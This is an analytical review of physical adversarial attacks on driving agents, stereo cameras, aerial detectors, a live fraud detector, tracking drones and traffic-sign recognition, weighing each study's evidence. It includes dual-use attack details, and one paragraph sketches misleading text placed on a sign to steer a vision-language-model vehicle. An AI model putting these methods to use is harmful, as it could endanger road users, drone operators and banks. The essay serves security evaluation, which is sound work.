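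Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues conclude that system-level failures arise only when an adversarial signal persists and several coordinated people amplify it. Wong and colleagues' results contradict this as a general rule, since a single stationary patch stopped three agents in the same simulator. That patch lay on the road in front of the car, and the attacker computed it with full knowledge of each vision model. The pedestrians' pattern was smaller, off to one side and computed on a surrogate model. Persistence appears to be one way to compensate for a weak signal, and a large, well-placed patch may work without it.

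Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues criticise an earlier CARLA attack, which aimed to make the car speed up and hit pedestrians, for its convenient placement of the pattern. The person wearing it stood still in the middle of the road, facing the car as it approached.

### What a simulator can settle

The main advantage of a simulator is that researchers can repeat the same approach with one component switched off. Wong and colleagues used this method to establish that TCP's rules had blocked the steering attack. On a real road, small differences in light and speed would make the comparison less certain, and a successful attack could injure someone.

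A simulator is much less reliable for estimating how often an attack would succeed in the real world. CARLA's daylight bleached the colours of the patches, so Wong and colleagues turned off the lighting effects on them. A printed patch would not keep its colours in this way, and the stopping attack might have been harder with realistic light. The agents they attacked were also competition entries from 2019 to 2023, and the researchers know of no deployed vehicle that uses them.

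The failed steering attacks are more convincing evidence than the successful stopping attacks because they failed under conditions that favoured the attacker. The test with a forced left turn is even stronger evidence because it shows that no patch could have achieved more by changing the predicted direction at those locations. Wong and colleagues calculated that the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible at 30% or more of the locations in the simulated town. But this protection requires accurate GPS, and in a real city tall buildings can distort the signal or an attacker could jam it. A manufacturer might also allow larger deviations from the planned route so that the car can get around a parked lorry.

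### Small vehicles with little to absorb an error

Nguyen, Lee and Husain ran small-scale attacks on real hardware, using two research platforms, a JetRacer and a Yahboom, that followed a marked track at one to two metres a second. A neural network predicted a point on the road ahead, and a simple controller converted the point's horizontal position directly into a steering angle. Each run lasted 13 seconds, and the attack started after five.

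For most of the attacks, the researchers assumed that the intruder had already broken into the vehicle's software and could alter images, delay frames or replace commands. They compared the effects on steering, computing load and frame rate. Altering pixels by repeated optimisation disturbed the steering but took a lot of computing, which slowed the control loop. Replacing the model's output changed the steering strongly and took almost no computing, so an intruder with this level of access could disturb the steering with less computing than an adversarial example required. Delaying or dropping frames mainly slowed the system and had little effect on steering.

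Nguyen, Lee and Husain suggest that a monitoring program could use these differences to identify the type of attack. For instance, an overloaded processor combined with erratic steering would indicate altered pixels. The steering results are weak evidence of how larger vehicles would behave, because the platforms had one camera and no other sensor to check it against. A wrong prediction therefore led almost directly to a wrong steering command.

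One of their attacks required no access to the software. A projector displayed false lane lines on the track, and the vehicle steered strongly off course without any unusual computing load. Because the camera recorded the lines as part of the scene, a monitor that looked only for signs of software intrusion would have missed the attack.

### Patterns that need no copy of the model

An attacker also doesn't have to compute the false lane lines against a model's parameters, as he would an adversarial patch. A vision-language model takes both pictures and text as input and can read words in the scene. If one helped to steer a drone or car, an attacker could similarly try putting a misleading instruction on a sign. He would need to guess which words the model would follow, but he wouldn't need its weights or a surrogate to optimise a pattern. People nearby could read the sign too, which makes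 it harder to disguise than a patch. Whether the vehicle followed the instruction would still depend on its other components. A rule like TCP's, for example, would override an instruction to turn off the route.

Repeated patterns can mislead stereo cameras for an even simpler reason. A stereo system has two cameras side by side and finds the same point in both images. The horizontal shift between the two positions, called the disparity, gives the distance:

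Z = fB/d

Z is the distance to the object, f is the camera's focal length in pixels, B is the space between the cameras and d is the disparity. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.3 metres apart, an object with a disparity of 30 pixels is 10 metres away. If the object has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels in the image, the software may match a stripe to its neighbour and get a disparity of 40 or 20 pixels, which puts the object at 7.5 or 15 metres.

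The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes tests by Sara Rampazzi's group and two Japanese universities. They found that simple visual patterns can trick several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In one test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and an autonomous vehicle's perception system underestimated the distance to part of that vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The researchers used simulations and a real vehicle at a controlled test site, and they will present the study at a computer security conference in November 2026.

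The press release says that a small, strategically placed pattern can be enough, but it gives no distances, error sizes or success rates, so it doesn't show how reliably the effect occurs. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that simply repeating a pattern within a small patch left the estimated distance at 7.1 metres, close to the true distance of 7. The researchers needed a more structured design to create enough ambiguity. The two findings are compatible if the effect depends strongly on the pattern, its size and the depth software.

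The error is also hard to measure outdoors. In the physical tests for *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025), a ground vehicle with stereo cameras mounted at the height of those on a typical SUV drove towards the patches and stopped two metres away. The vehicle had no lidar to measure the true distance, so the researchers used an estimated disparity as their reference.

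*Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes an attack that covers a whole object in a computed texture, making it blend into the background in the depth estimate. According to the paper, this caused missed obstacles and faulty path planning in a full driving system. A tracker's memory protects less against this attack than in the stop-sign example, because the texture covers the object from every side and can keep producing the same error as the car approaches.

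Rampazzi points out that fences and other regular structures can cause the problem by accident. Manufacturers therefore have a safety reason to fix it even if nobody ever exploits it. Her group modified conventional depth software to recognise repeated patterns and avoid choosing a wrong match, and also modified AI models. A lidar or radar reading could also reveal that the distance is wrong, but a cautious planner might still brake if only one sensor showed an obstacle close ahead.

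## Outdoor trials of printed patterns seen from the air

Two research teams printed adversarial patches about a metre wide, fixed them to car roofs, filmed the cars from above and reached opposite conclusions. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reported that its patches cut a car detector's scores by 25% to 85%. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) described its patches as "entirely ineffective" after a trial in the Californian desert.

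Both teams ran their detectors on recorded footage, and no drone reacted to the output. The results therefore describe model-level success only.

### The two trials

| | Du and colleagues | Hartnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Camera height | 40 m (building) and 60 m (drone) | Mostly 122 m (drone) |
| Main patches | 1.19 × 0.84 m on the roof, or three 3.2 × 0.2 m strips around the car | 1.2 × 1.2 m, on the roof or on the ground |
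| Detector | YOLOv3, trained on overhead pictures of cars | Four versions of Faster R-CNN, three of them trained on overhead pictures |
| Pictures used to compute the patch | The same two sites from the same heights | Existing satellite, aircraft and drone collections |
| Light | Sun and shade | Bright sun, with glare and dust |
| Intended effect | A lower score for the car | False detections on the patch and missed objects nearby |
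| Measure of success | Average score with the patch, compared with the average without it | Whether any frame showed the intended effect |

The score in the car-patch trial is objectness, the detector's confidence that a box contains an object. The averages Du and colleagues list correspond to reductions of 25% to 80%, and the top of that range is slightly below the 85% in their text. An 80% reduction lowers a score of 0.95 to 0.19, so a detector that reports only boxes above 0.5 would no longer report the car. A 25% reduction lowers it to 0.71, which the detector would still report.

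They also inserted patches into photographs digitally, including random patterns that they had not optimised. The table compares the average reductions in score:

| | Random pattern, digital | Computed pattern, digital | Computed pattern, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, on the roof | 29% | 71% | 66% to 80% |
| Street, around the car | 22% | 81% | 57% (grey car), 25% (white car) |
| Car park, on the roof | 51% | 88% | 79% (blue car), 49% (grey car), 25% (white car) |

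Du and colleagues report no test of a printed random pattern, so the closest control is their digital one. On the street, the printed roof patches had a clearly larger effect than the digital random pattern. In the car park, the patch on the grey car only matched the random pattern, and the patch on the white car did worse. The comparison is rough because the digital figures are averages over many cars. Still, the smaller reductions may be due more to having a sheet of paper on the roof than to the pattern printed on it.

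A drone followed a Jeep through the desert in 22 video sequences. Hartnett and colleagues tried several patch sizes and types of paper and ran all four detectors on the footage, testing each patch on the model it was made for and on the three others. They found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. Close-up phone pictures of the prints did produce false detections, so the prints weren't simply faulty. Digital copies inserted into the desert footage also worked.

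### Why the results differ

Patch size relative to the car doesn't explain the disagreement. Assuming a car measures 4.5 by 1.8 metres from above, the roof patch in the successful trial covered about an eighth of it, and the desert patch covered more.

Camera height is a more plausible explanation. With a video camera 1,920 pixels wide and an 84-degree field of view, a patch 1.2 metres wide would span about 32 pixels from 40 metres, 21 from 60 metres and only 10 from 122 metres. The design on the larger desert patches was 320 pixels wide, so from 122 metres each camera pixel would average a block of about 30 by 30 design pixels, and little of the pattern would survive. However, the desert patches also failed in the closer shots, so height can't be the whole explanation.

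Hartnett and colleagues suspect that a mismatch of scale was the main reason their patches did poorly outdoors. They computed one patch, 160 pixels wide, on satellite pictures in which each pixel represents 30 centimetres of ground. At that scale the patch would be 48 metres across, but they printed it at 1.2 metres, 40 times smaller. In one digital example, shrinking either the patch or the background picture to 89.5% of its size removed the effect. They prepared one patch for changes of scale, but only between half and double the original size, and it did no better outdoors. Du and colleagues matched the digital patch to its printed size from the start.

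Du and colleagues' attack directly lowered the detector's score for the car, whereas the desert patches worked mostly by attracting false detections. On digital pictures from a low-flying drone, the larger desert patch cut average precision, which falls with both false and missed detections, from 0.71 to 0.02. Average recall, which reflects only how many real vehicles the detector finds, fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. Even in digital images, then, this patch added false detections more than it hid the vehicle. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that such a patch makes little sense on a vehicle that someone wants to hide, and say they attached it to the Jeep for convenience.

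Finally, the measures differ in how they count a partial effect. A fall from 0.95 to 0.71 counts as a 25% reduction in the car-patch trial, but it would have looked like a failure in the desert trial because the box would still be there. This difference could explain the weakest results, but not reductions of 70% or 80%.

No one has tested either team's patches under the other team's conditions, so how much each difference contributed is unknown. The mismatch of scale and the use of local photographs seem to matter most for measuring the threat, since both concern what the attacker knew in advance. Du and colleagues' attacker had photographed the site from the camera's height and knew every parameter of the detector, while the desert attacker knew the detector but not the scene.

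### What gets lost between the screen and the camera

In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) measured several of the physical losses separately, mostly in a simulated city seen from almost directly overhead. They computed patches against one detector and one segmentation model (which labels each pixel as vehicle, road and so on), then tested them on eleven models. An attack succeeded if a model that had located the vehicle without the patch failed to locate it with the patch. As a control, they put an ordinary printed marking of the same size on the same vehicles.

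Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found that the printed colours were on average 46% less vivid than requested. They then computed three patches using an idealised set of colours and three using colours their printer could produce, keeping all other settings the same. The printable patches were more effective against three of six standard segmentation models, but less effective against two of four detectors and against a model that finds objects from a text description. Restricting a patch to printable colours therefore doesn't necessarily weaken the attack. Tests with eleven more patches showed that neither the vividness nor the number of colours explained the difference, and the researchers did not identify the cause.

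The printable patch covers fewer pixels when seen from farther away, and it also worked less often. From nearly overhead, it defeated the known segmentation model in 69% of views at 19 to 30 metres, 18% at 30 to 40 metres and 4% at 50 to 63 metres. Each percentage comes from only 55 to 68 views of three vehicles, but the decline is steep. The desert drone flew about twice as high as the top of this range.

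Movement during the exposure blurs the pattern. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 28 centimetres in a fiftieth of a second, about a quarter of the width of a metre-scale patch, though the exposure can be much shorter in bright light. In the street trial, roof patches cut scores by 66% and 71% on moving cars, compared with 72% to 80% on stationary ones. The moving cars also passed through sun and shade, so the difference can't be attributed to blur alone. The simulation did not include motion blur.

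**Light and shadow.** On the street, shade made no difference to the patch on the grey car and slightly helped the one on the white car. The largest reduction in the car park was also in the shade, but that car was never tested in the sun. In simulation, the success rate ranged from 11% in the evening to 17% in the morning. Lighting therefore seems to matter less than distance, although none of these tests isolates the effect of a shadow across part of the patch.

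**Angle.** A drone viewing a car at 60 degrees from the vertical is twice as far away as one directly overhead at the same height, and the flat patch appears half as deep, so it covers an eighth as many pixels. In the simulation, success fell from 29% within 10 degrees of vertical to 4% at 40 to 50 degrees and zero beyond 60. This seriously limits the patch's ability to hide a car from a drone following behind it.

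The printable patch beat the ordinary marking by 12.7 percentage points on the segmentation model that the attacker knew, but by only 1.7 points on a related model from the same family. The largest gain, almost 60 points, was on a model that located only 27% of the vehicles without a patch. Against detectors, including the one the attacker knew, no patch beat the ordinary marking by more than 2.6 points. Having any marking on the vehicle accounted for half to nine tenths of the raw success against detectors.

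These detector results probably differ so much from the large reductions on the Australian team's street partly because of how many situations a single patch had to cover. When Shrestha and colleagues fitted a separate printable patch to each of 24 pictures, all 24 attacks on the segmentation model succeeded. One patch for all vehicles and viewpoints succeeded on 42% of the same pictures. A patch made for one street and one camera height falls between these cases. An attacker who knows where the camera will be might therefore do much better than one who needs a patch that works anywhere, but the per-picture figure is an upper limit, because those patches never had to work after being printed or from a different view.

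### Printed results from 2026

Shrestha and colleagues also printed their patch, stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them at distances scaled to match a drone's view. Of 24 pairs of pictures with and without the patch, 21 corresponded to heights within the simulated range. The detector found the vehicle in both pictures of all 21 pairs. The patch's only success came at a closer distance, outside that range.

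From these 21 failures, the researchers calculate a 95% upper bound on the true success rate. At that rate, 21 straight failures would happen only 5% of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 13.3%

The simulation had predicted 12.1%, so the printed test doesn't show whether the attack got weaker in the real world. The bound also assumes that the 21 pairs are independent, although they came from only seven camera positions. With seven independent attempts, the same formula gives a bound of about 35%. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that they would need about a hundred usable pairs to distinguish the predicted rate from zero, and they stress that their bound doesn't apply to full-size vehicles outdoors. They couldn't test the segmentation models, where the simulated attack was strongest, because too few of the unpatched photographs gave a usable result.

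The other 2026 study, Woo and Lee's *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, repeated the digital part of the car-patch experiment and added a layout with strips on only two sides of the car. The paper also describes printing and filming, but its table of physical results cites Du and colleagues and has the same scores and frame counts as theirs. The two papers should therefore count as one outdoor trial. Shrestha and colleagues incorrectly cite Woo and Lee as independent support for a gap between digital and physical results.

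Woo and Lee's digital results are new, and they depend heavily on the measure used. Without a patch, the detector's average precision was 56%. A computed roof patch cut it to 6%, and a random pattern of the same size cut it to 20%, nearly three quarters of the computed patch's drop. Measured by objectness, the random pattern had only 40% of the computed patch's effect. Woo and Lee also conclude from objectness that simulating bad weather while computing a patch doesn't make it stronger, but average precision fell further with the weather-trained patches in all three layouts.

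### Strong patches and inconspicuous ones

A brightly patterned sheet on a car roof may hide the car from detection software but make it more noticeable to people nearby. Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022) raise this objection to on-target patches in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, and they also tried placing patches beside the target. Their benchmark covers several types of detector, with aircraft as the targets. The largest drops in average precision they report are 87.86% when the attacker knew the detector and 85.48% when the attacker didn't. Their physical tests used scaled-down scenes.

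Outdoors, moving the pattern off the car made it less effective. On stationary cars in the sun, Du and colleagues' strips cut the grey car's score by 57%, compared with 75% for the roof patch. For the white car, the reductions were 25% and 72%. In digital tests, the strips had worked better than the roof patch. Woo and Lee suggest that strips depend on their exact position relative to the car, which small placement errors and changes of view disturb, whereas a roof patch moves with the car. Strips on the ground also protect a car only while it is parked.

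Attackers can also make the patch blend in. Kong, Liang and Ren (2024), in *Environmental Matching Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection*, used an image generator to keep a patch's colours close to those of its surroundings while letting its texture vary more freely. They report that their patch performed within two percentage points of an unrestricted patch in digital tests and outperformed it in specific physical scenes.

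Shrestha and colleagues found that restrictions weakened the attack much more when they covered more than colour. With a 1.2-metre patch, success against the known segmentation model fell from 4.2% without restrictions to 0.1% when the patch had to use coarse detail, even areas of colour and a limited palette, and also resemble an ordinary cargo marking. The two studies attacked different kinds of model, so comparing them doesn't show which restriction caused the larger effect.

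How inconspicuous a patch must be depends on who is looking. A passer-by sees a square metre of printed paper in full detail, however well its colours match the road. Someone watching video shot from 120 metres up may see the patch as a blotch ten pixels wide, but would probably still see the car.

### Patches compared with ordinary camouflage

Hartnett and colleagues argue that a computed patch is a serious new threat only if it works at least about as well as cheaper methods already available, such as hiding vehicles with camouflage or misleading observers with decoys. They add that the patches were difficult to use as well as ineffective, because someone had to choose the size, paper and position, and collect suitable pictures beforehand.

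The controls in the other studies support part of this argument. If a random pattern or a plain marking produces much of the effect, an attacker could skip the optimisation and use any large sheet. But the street results suggest that the computed pattern can add a good deal when the attacker knows the site and the detector. Ordinary camouflage also has drawbacks, since a net over the whole car has to come off before anyone can drive it, while a roof patch can stay on.

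The team didn't test camouflage or decoys, so the desert trial can't settle the comparison. They also describe their detectors as modestly trained, and they used one type of attack and mostly left out the simulated changes of view that help patches keep working outdoors. Their conclusion is therefore narrower than the phrase "entirely ineffective" suggests. They say that physical attacks on overhead detectors are harder to put into practice than earlier work implied and pose no immediate threat, but they don't claim that no such attack could work.

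## Tests against a live fraud detector, commercial drones and commercial cars

Researchers seldom get to attack a system that a company uses or sells. Three studies did, attacking a fraud detector in production, three consumer drones and four cars. The attacks mostly worked less often on these products than on the models the researchers had developed them on. An attacker usually knows less about a product than about a research model, and products also contain components that research models lack. The studies differ in how well they separate these two causes.

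### Loan applications and the decision threshold

Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues at Sony (2021) tested whether attack software written for image classifiers would also work on fraud detectors. In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, they ran three attacks from a public toolkit on the German Credit dataset, which holds 1,000 loan applications. They treated the 300 rejected applications as frauds, since an attacker would want to turn a rejection into an acceptance.

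Their detector was an XGBoost model with a decision threshold of 0.192. Fraud detectors often need a threshold well below 0.5, because a model trained on few frauds gives low risk scores to almost everything. Lowering this detector's threshold raised recall on validation data from 38% to 95% and cut precision from 67% to 43%. With the lower threshold, the detector correctly flagged 82 applications in the test data, and the researchers tried to get them accepted.

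At first, all three attacks failed on every application because the attack software stopped altering an application once its score fell below 0.5, while the detector rejected anything above 0.192. One application in the paper scored 0.275 before any change, so the unmodified software would have counted it as already accepted. When the researchers set the software to use the real threshold, each attack succeeded on all 82 applications. The initial failures are therefore no evidence that the detector was robust. A bank that tested its own detector with the default settings could get the same falsely reassuring result.

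Many of the altered applications were impossible, with negative counts or fractional values in yes-or-no fields. The researchers added three restrictions. They first corrected illegal values, then penalised changes to ten fields that they expected a human reviewer to check. Finally, they locked four fields, including age and credit history, that they assumed an applicant could not change. All three attacks still succeeded every time.

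| | Boundary attack | HopSkipJump | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal values before any restriction | 47.6% | 87.0% | 1.6% |
| Changes to checked fields, legal values only | 592 | 554 | 159 |
| The same, with those changes penalised | 214 | 465 | 133 |
| The same, with four fields also locked | 228 | 418 | 153 |

Under all the restrictions, the attacks altered an average of about two to five of the ten checked fields per application. No human reviewed the results, so it is unknown how suspicious these changes would seem. In the paper's example, changing only the status of the applicant's current account got the loan accepted, though a lender could often verify that field.

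This problem was also easier than the one in the offline bank experiments. The researchers corrected each field separately and did not have to keep sums and averages of past payments consistent. The software could also query the target model without limit, and one of the attacks used the model's exact risk scores.

### Forty-four altered frauds in a production system

Cartella and colleagues used a surrogate model to alter fraudulent transactions, then submitted 44 of them to a live fraud detection system. They did not disclose the system or the type of transaction, for security reasons. The system gave 35 of the 44 (80%) a lower risk score than the original fraud and accepted six (13.6%) without human review.

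Six successes in 44 attempts are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 6% to 27%, using the Wilson method, a standard choice for small samples. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, but they all relied on the same surrogate approach, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

A fraud that a detector has flagged already has an unusually high score, so almost any edit is more likely to lower the score than to raise it. This makes the lower scores weaker evidence that the attack software worked than they seem. The odds of getting 35 or more decreases out of 44 by chance would be about one in 19,000 only if every edit were equally likely to raise or lower a score. The paper reports no control group of randomly edited frauds, so it doesn't show how much the attack software contributed. Random edits might also have got some of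 the six accepted frauds past the detector.

The attacker in this test had the system's training data but did not know which kind of model it used. The researchers defend giving the attacker this data on the principle that each layer of a system should be secure even if another fails. That makes sense for a security audit, but an outside fraudster would rarely have the data and would probably do worse without it. However, 13.6% isn't an upper limit, because the team planned to aim for lower scores on the surrogate, which would leave more room for differences between the two models.

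The fall from 100% to 13.6% also has several possible causes. The dataset changed, the attacker lost direct access to the target model, and the production system may have contained rules that the surrogate lacked. Cartella and colleagues couldn't repeat the live test on loan applications because they had no deployed loan system to test.

With the invented costs used earlier (500 euros lost on each failure and 80 euros spent on each attempt), a fraudster who succeeded 13.6% of the time would need to gain about 3,750 euros from each success to break even. The figure would be about 8,600 euros at the low end of the interval and 1,700 at the high end. These figures assume he keeps the money from every accepted fraud, but some victims would complain in time. The paper doesn't report what happened to the six transactions after they were accepted, or what reviewers decided about the other 38.

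### An umbrella that pulls a drone closer

A drone that judges distance by the size of its tracking box will fly closer if the box shrinks. Xie and colleagues exploited this in what they call a distance-pulling attack. The person the drone is following opens an umbrella printed with a computed pattern and points it at the drone, and the tracker mistakes a small part of the pattern for its target. The researchers argue that this achieves more than making the drone lose its target, because an operator can reselect a lost target but can't easily recover a captured drone.

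Suppose a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels follows a person 1.8 metres tall from 12 metres away. The box is 150 pixels high. If the tracker locks on to an area of the umbrella 0.9 metres high, the box shrinks to 75 pixels. The drone then flies forward until the box is 150 pixels high again, at a distance of 6 metres.

To bring the drone even closer, the pattern must make the area the tracker selects keep shrinking during the approach. Xie and colleagues therefore computed some of their patterns, which they call progressive, on simulated views of the whole approach.

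At one point the paper overstates the effect by equating halving the area of the box with halving the distance, although the underlying proof uses lengths. A box with half the area is still about 71% as high, so the drone in the example would stop at about 8.5 metres instead of 6.

The researchers measured success by three distances. At 9 metres, someone could capture the drone with a net gun. At 6 metres, an attacker could use a projector to mislead the cameras that some drones use to avoid obstacles. They counted 0.5 metres as a collision.

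### The self-built drone never took off

The paper's 100% success rate comes from tests on a drone that the team built and whose tracking model the attacker knew completely. For safety and easier measurement, an operator carried the drone towards the umbrella instead of flying it. The team assumed the drone would have stopped where the box returned to its original size. The tests used the same person and location as the videos used to compute the patterns.

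The tests covered four tracking models from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres. Every trial ended within 9 metres, and all but one ended within 6. Some trials started within 9 metres, so the capture result partly reflects the starting distances.

The collision results are more informative. The team tried progressive patterns on two of the trackers, and they brought the drone within half a metre in all seven trials with each tracker. The ordinary patterns never did so with any tracker. Since the rest of the set-up stayed the same, this is good evidence that the progressive design worked. However, seven successes out of seven are compatible with a true success rate as low as 65%, and because the drone was carried by hand, the trials did not include the effects of wind, momentum or delays in the flight controller.

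### Ten flights with each commercial drone

Xie and colleagues did not reverse-engineer the commercial drones. They flew them against umbrellas whose patterns they had computed on public tracking models. Only one of at least four patterns worked, but it worked on all three drones:

| Drone | Starting distance | Ended within 9 m | Ended within 6 m | Collision (0.5 m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
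| DJI Neo | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 8 of 10 |

The 95% intervals are wide. Six successes in ten flights are compatible with a true rate of about 31% to 83%, and eight successes with a rate of about 49% to 94%. The attack failed in all ten flights against the Mini 4 Pro, but the true collision rate could still be as high as 28%.

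The Mini 4 Pro figures count flights that ended within net-gun range, not captures. The drone had to come only 3 metres closer to reach that range, and an observer estimated its position from markers on the ground. The team demonstrated a capture with a net gun separately.

The attack succeeded most often against the two smaller drones, which were also the easiest to reach without it. They already fly about 2 metres from their target, where a person might hit them with an ordinary umbrella. The researchers suspect that these drones lack the Mini 4 Pro's checks on the tracking state.

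The commercial tests also don't confirm the 100% result, because they used a different kind of pattern. The pattern that fooled the commercial drones wasn't progressive, and that kind of pattern never caused a collision on the self-built drone.

### How much the pattern mattered

Xie and colleagues provide some good evidence that the pattern caused the drones to approach. A plain black umbrella had no effect in ten tests, and another pattern with similar brightness also failed, so covering the person or showing bright colours was not enough. A screen recording from the Mini 4 Pro's controller showed the tracking box shrinking to a small part of the umbrella while the drone flew forward at 5 metres per second and descended at 2.5.

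However, the researchers report no flights against the commercial drones using an umbrella printed with a photograph of the person. Such a photograph requires no machine learning to produce, and it might have worked as well as the successful pattern. In offline tests on recorded video, against the tracker for which they had computed that pattern, the photograph scored 46.3% and the pattern 42.0%. Progressive patterns scored 78.7% offline on the same tracker, but none worked on the commercial drones.

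These offline scores are averages over strict and lenient definitions of success, so they aren't probabilities of fooling a drone. Neither is the 18.2% that the successful pattern averaged against trackers it had not been computed for. A flight can succeed even if the pattern meets only the lenient definitions, which is one reason that 18.2% offline is compatible with 60% to 80% in some flight tests. Patterns computed on simulated approaches transferred worse, averaging 4.0% across all trackers, compared with 13.1% for ordinary patterns. An attacker may therefore have to choose between a strong effect on a known tracker and some effect on an unknown one.

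UC Irvine (2026), the researchers' university, suggests that criminals could use the attack against police and border patrol drones, or stalking victims could use it to get rid of a drone. The tests are closer to the stalking case because they used consumer drones at short range. Xie and colleagues mention a police drone whose zoom camera can follow a vehicle from 4.8 kilometres away. A person on the ground may not see a drone at that distance, which would prevent them from pointing an umbrella at it.

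### Would anyone notice the umbrella?

The researchers showed 200 people in the United States a video of a crowd in which one person held an umbrella in dry weather. Of these viewers, 58% didn't notice the umbrella, and 9.5% paid it special attention. Participants then compared the patterned umbrella with eight commercial designs. Ten people, or 5%, found it the most suspicious, although the paper's main text gives 5.9%. If the roughly 73% who picked any umbrella had chosen at random, about 8% of participants would have picked each design.

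The survey suggests that passers-by wouldn't take much notice. But the person most likely to stop the attack is the drone's operator, who sees the target open a strange umbrella and point it at the camera just before the drone speeds up. The survey did not put participants in the operator's position.

Xie and colleagues informed DJI and HoverAir before publishing. According to DroneXL (2026), the paper appeared as a preprint in September 2025, five months before its conference presentation. Tom's Hardware's *California scientists 'FlyTrap attack' on DJI drones demonstrated* also reports the warning but includes no response from either company. The published tests show how the drones behaved before any fix the makers may have added since.

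### What might protect a drone

Some existing defences check whether a tracker's output is consistent with other evidence. Xie and colleagues tested three of them offline. PercepGuard, which judges whether a box moves and changes shape like a pedestrian, raised an alarm for 61% of the original attacks and 0.7% of normal tracking. The researchers then computed new patterns to evade it, and it raised an alarm for 2.8% of those attacks.

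VOGUES, which compares the tracker with an object detector and the person's pose, still caught 52% of attacks the researchers had adapted to it. But it also raised an alarm for 66% of ordinary umbrellas, so a drone relying on it would be of little use in the rain. VisionGuard, which looks for abnormal drone movement, missed a simulated attack at every setting the team tried.

Most of these results are for an attacker who knows both the tracker and the defence. The pattern that worked on the commercial drones wasn't adapted to get past a defence, so even an imperfect check might stop it, but the researchers didn't test this on those drones.

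A range sensor that works independently of the camera would address the weakness more directly. heise online traces the problem to tracking that relies solely on optical recognition. In the earlier example, the drone is 6 metres from the target, but the tracker's box is still 150 pixels high. If a laser or radar sensor measured that distance, the drone could calculate that the target was only 0.9 metres tall, half its original height, and then stop or alert its operator. A simpler rule would keep the drone beyond a fixed distance from the target, regardless of the tracker's output.

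Xie and colleagues don't evaluate a range sensor, so it's uncertain how well one would work. It might measure the distance to a branch or another person by mistake, and it would add weight and cost to a very small drone. A second camera would be less independent than a range sensor, since the projector attack at 6 metres targets distance estimates from pairs of cameras.

### Hiding traffic signs from four commercial cars

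Cars with traffic-sign recognition use a camera behind the windscreen to read signs and show them to the driver, and some cars also respond to them automatically. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether stickers could hide signs from such systems in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. The study comes from the same UC Irvine group as the umbrella attack. Earlier researchers had tested attacks on one unnamed car model in 2022 and one Tesla model in 2024, trying each attack only once.

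The researchers chose three published attacks that had already transferred between models outdoors, and had to rebuild them because nobody had released the code. On the models the attacks were designed for, two of the copies worked about as well as the originals and the third worked better, so faulty copies probably don't explain the results that follow.

The researchers borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, which they do not name. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits. One car did both, so there were five functions in total. The researchers computed each of the three attacks on two public detectors, which gave six stickered versions of each sign, and drove past each version three times. They counted an attack as successful if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it.

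| Function | Sign hidden | Remembers a sign after 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | 0 of 18 runs | No |
| Car 2, stop sign | 6 of 18 runs | Yes |
| Car 2, speed limit | 0 of 18 runs | Yes |
| Car 3, speed limit | 0 of 18 runs | Yes |
| Car 4, speed limit | 0 of 18 runs | Yes |

All six successes came from two versions of the stop sign, each of which worked in all three runs on the same car. The other 28 combinations never worked, so the overall success rate was 6.7%. In the original papers, the same attacks had transferred between research models 51.6% of the time on average. An attacker couldn't have predicted from the published rates which sticker would work. The attack that had transferred least often, at 18.9%, produced one of the two signs that worked, while the one that had reached 89.8% failed on all four cars.

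Three runs can't establish that an attack always or never works. Three successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 44%, and three failures with a success rate as high as 56%. Wang and colleagues point out that 30 runs per combination would take so long that the sunlight would change during the test.

The tests took place on an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, with the car travelling at 5 miles an hour. At that speed, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 miles an hour. The camera had about six times as long to recognise each sign as it would on an ordinary street, so hiding the sign was harder.

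Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is too high because it includes every car sold by five brands, while the team tested only one model from each of four brands. Newer software may also behave differently. The University of Florida's more recent test with a real vehicle measured effects on distance estimates, not sign recognition.

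### Signs that a car remembers

While looking for an explanation of the low success rate, Wang and colleagues found what they call spatial memorisation. They parked each car in front of a sign, showed the sign for one or three seconds, then hid it for up to a minute before driving past its former position. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. These cars had stored the sign's type and location, and cleared the record only after passing that spot. Ordinary object tracking usually retains an object for no more than about three seconds.

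With this kind of memory, a hiding attack has to work throughout the approach, because the car needs to recognise the sign only once. An attack that makes the car see a false sign has the opposite advantage, since it needs to succeed only once. If there are *m* separate chances to recognise the sign, and an attack succeeds at each with probability *f*, then

hiding succeeds in *f*ᵐ of passes

a false sign succeeds in 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵐ of passes

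In a simplified case, a car sees a sign in 20 independent frames and remembers it after a single recognition. An attack that hides a real sign in 90% of frames keeps the car from recognizing it in only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of passes. A false sign recognized in 90% of frames is remembered in almost every pass, and one recognized in only 10% of frames is still remembered in 88% of passes.

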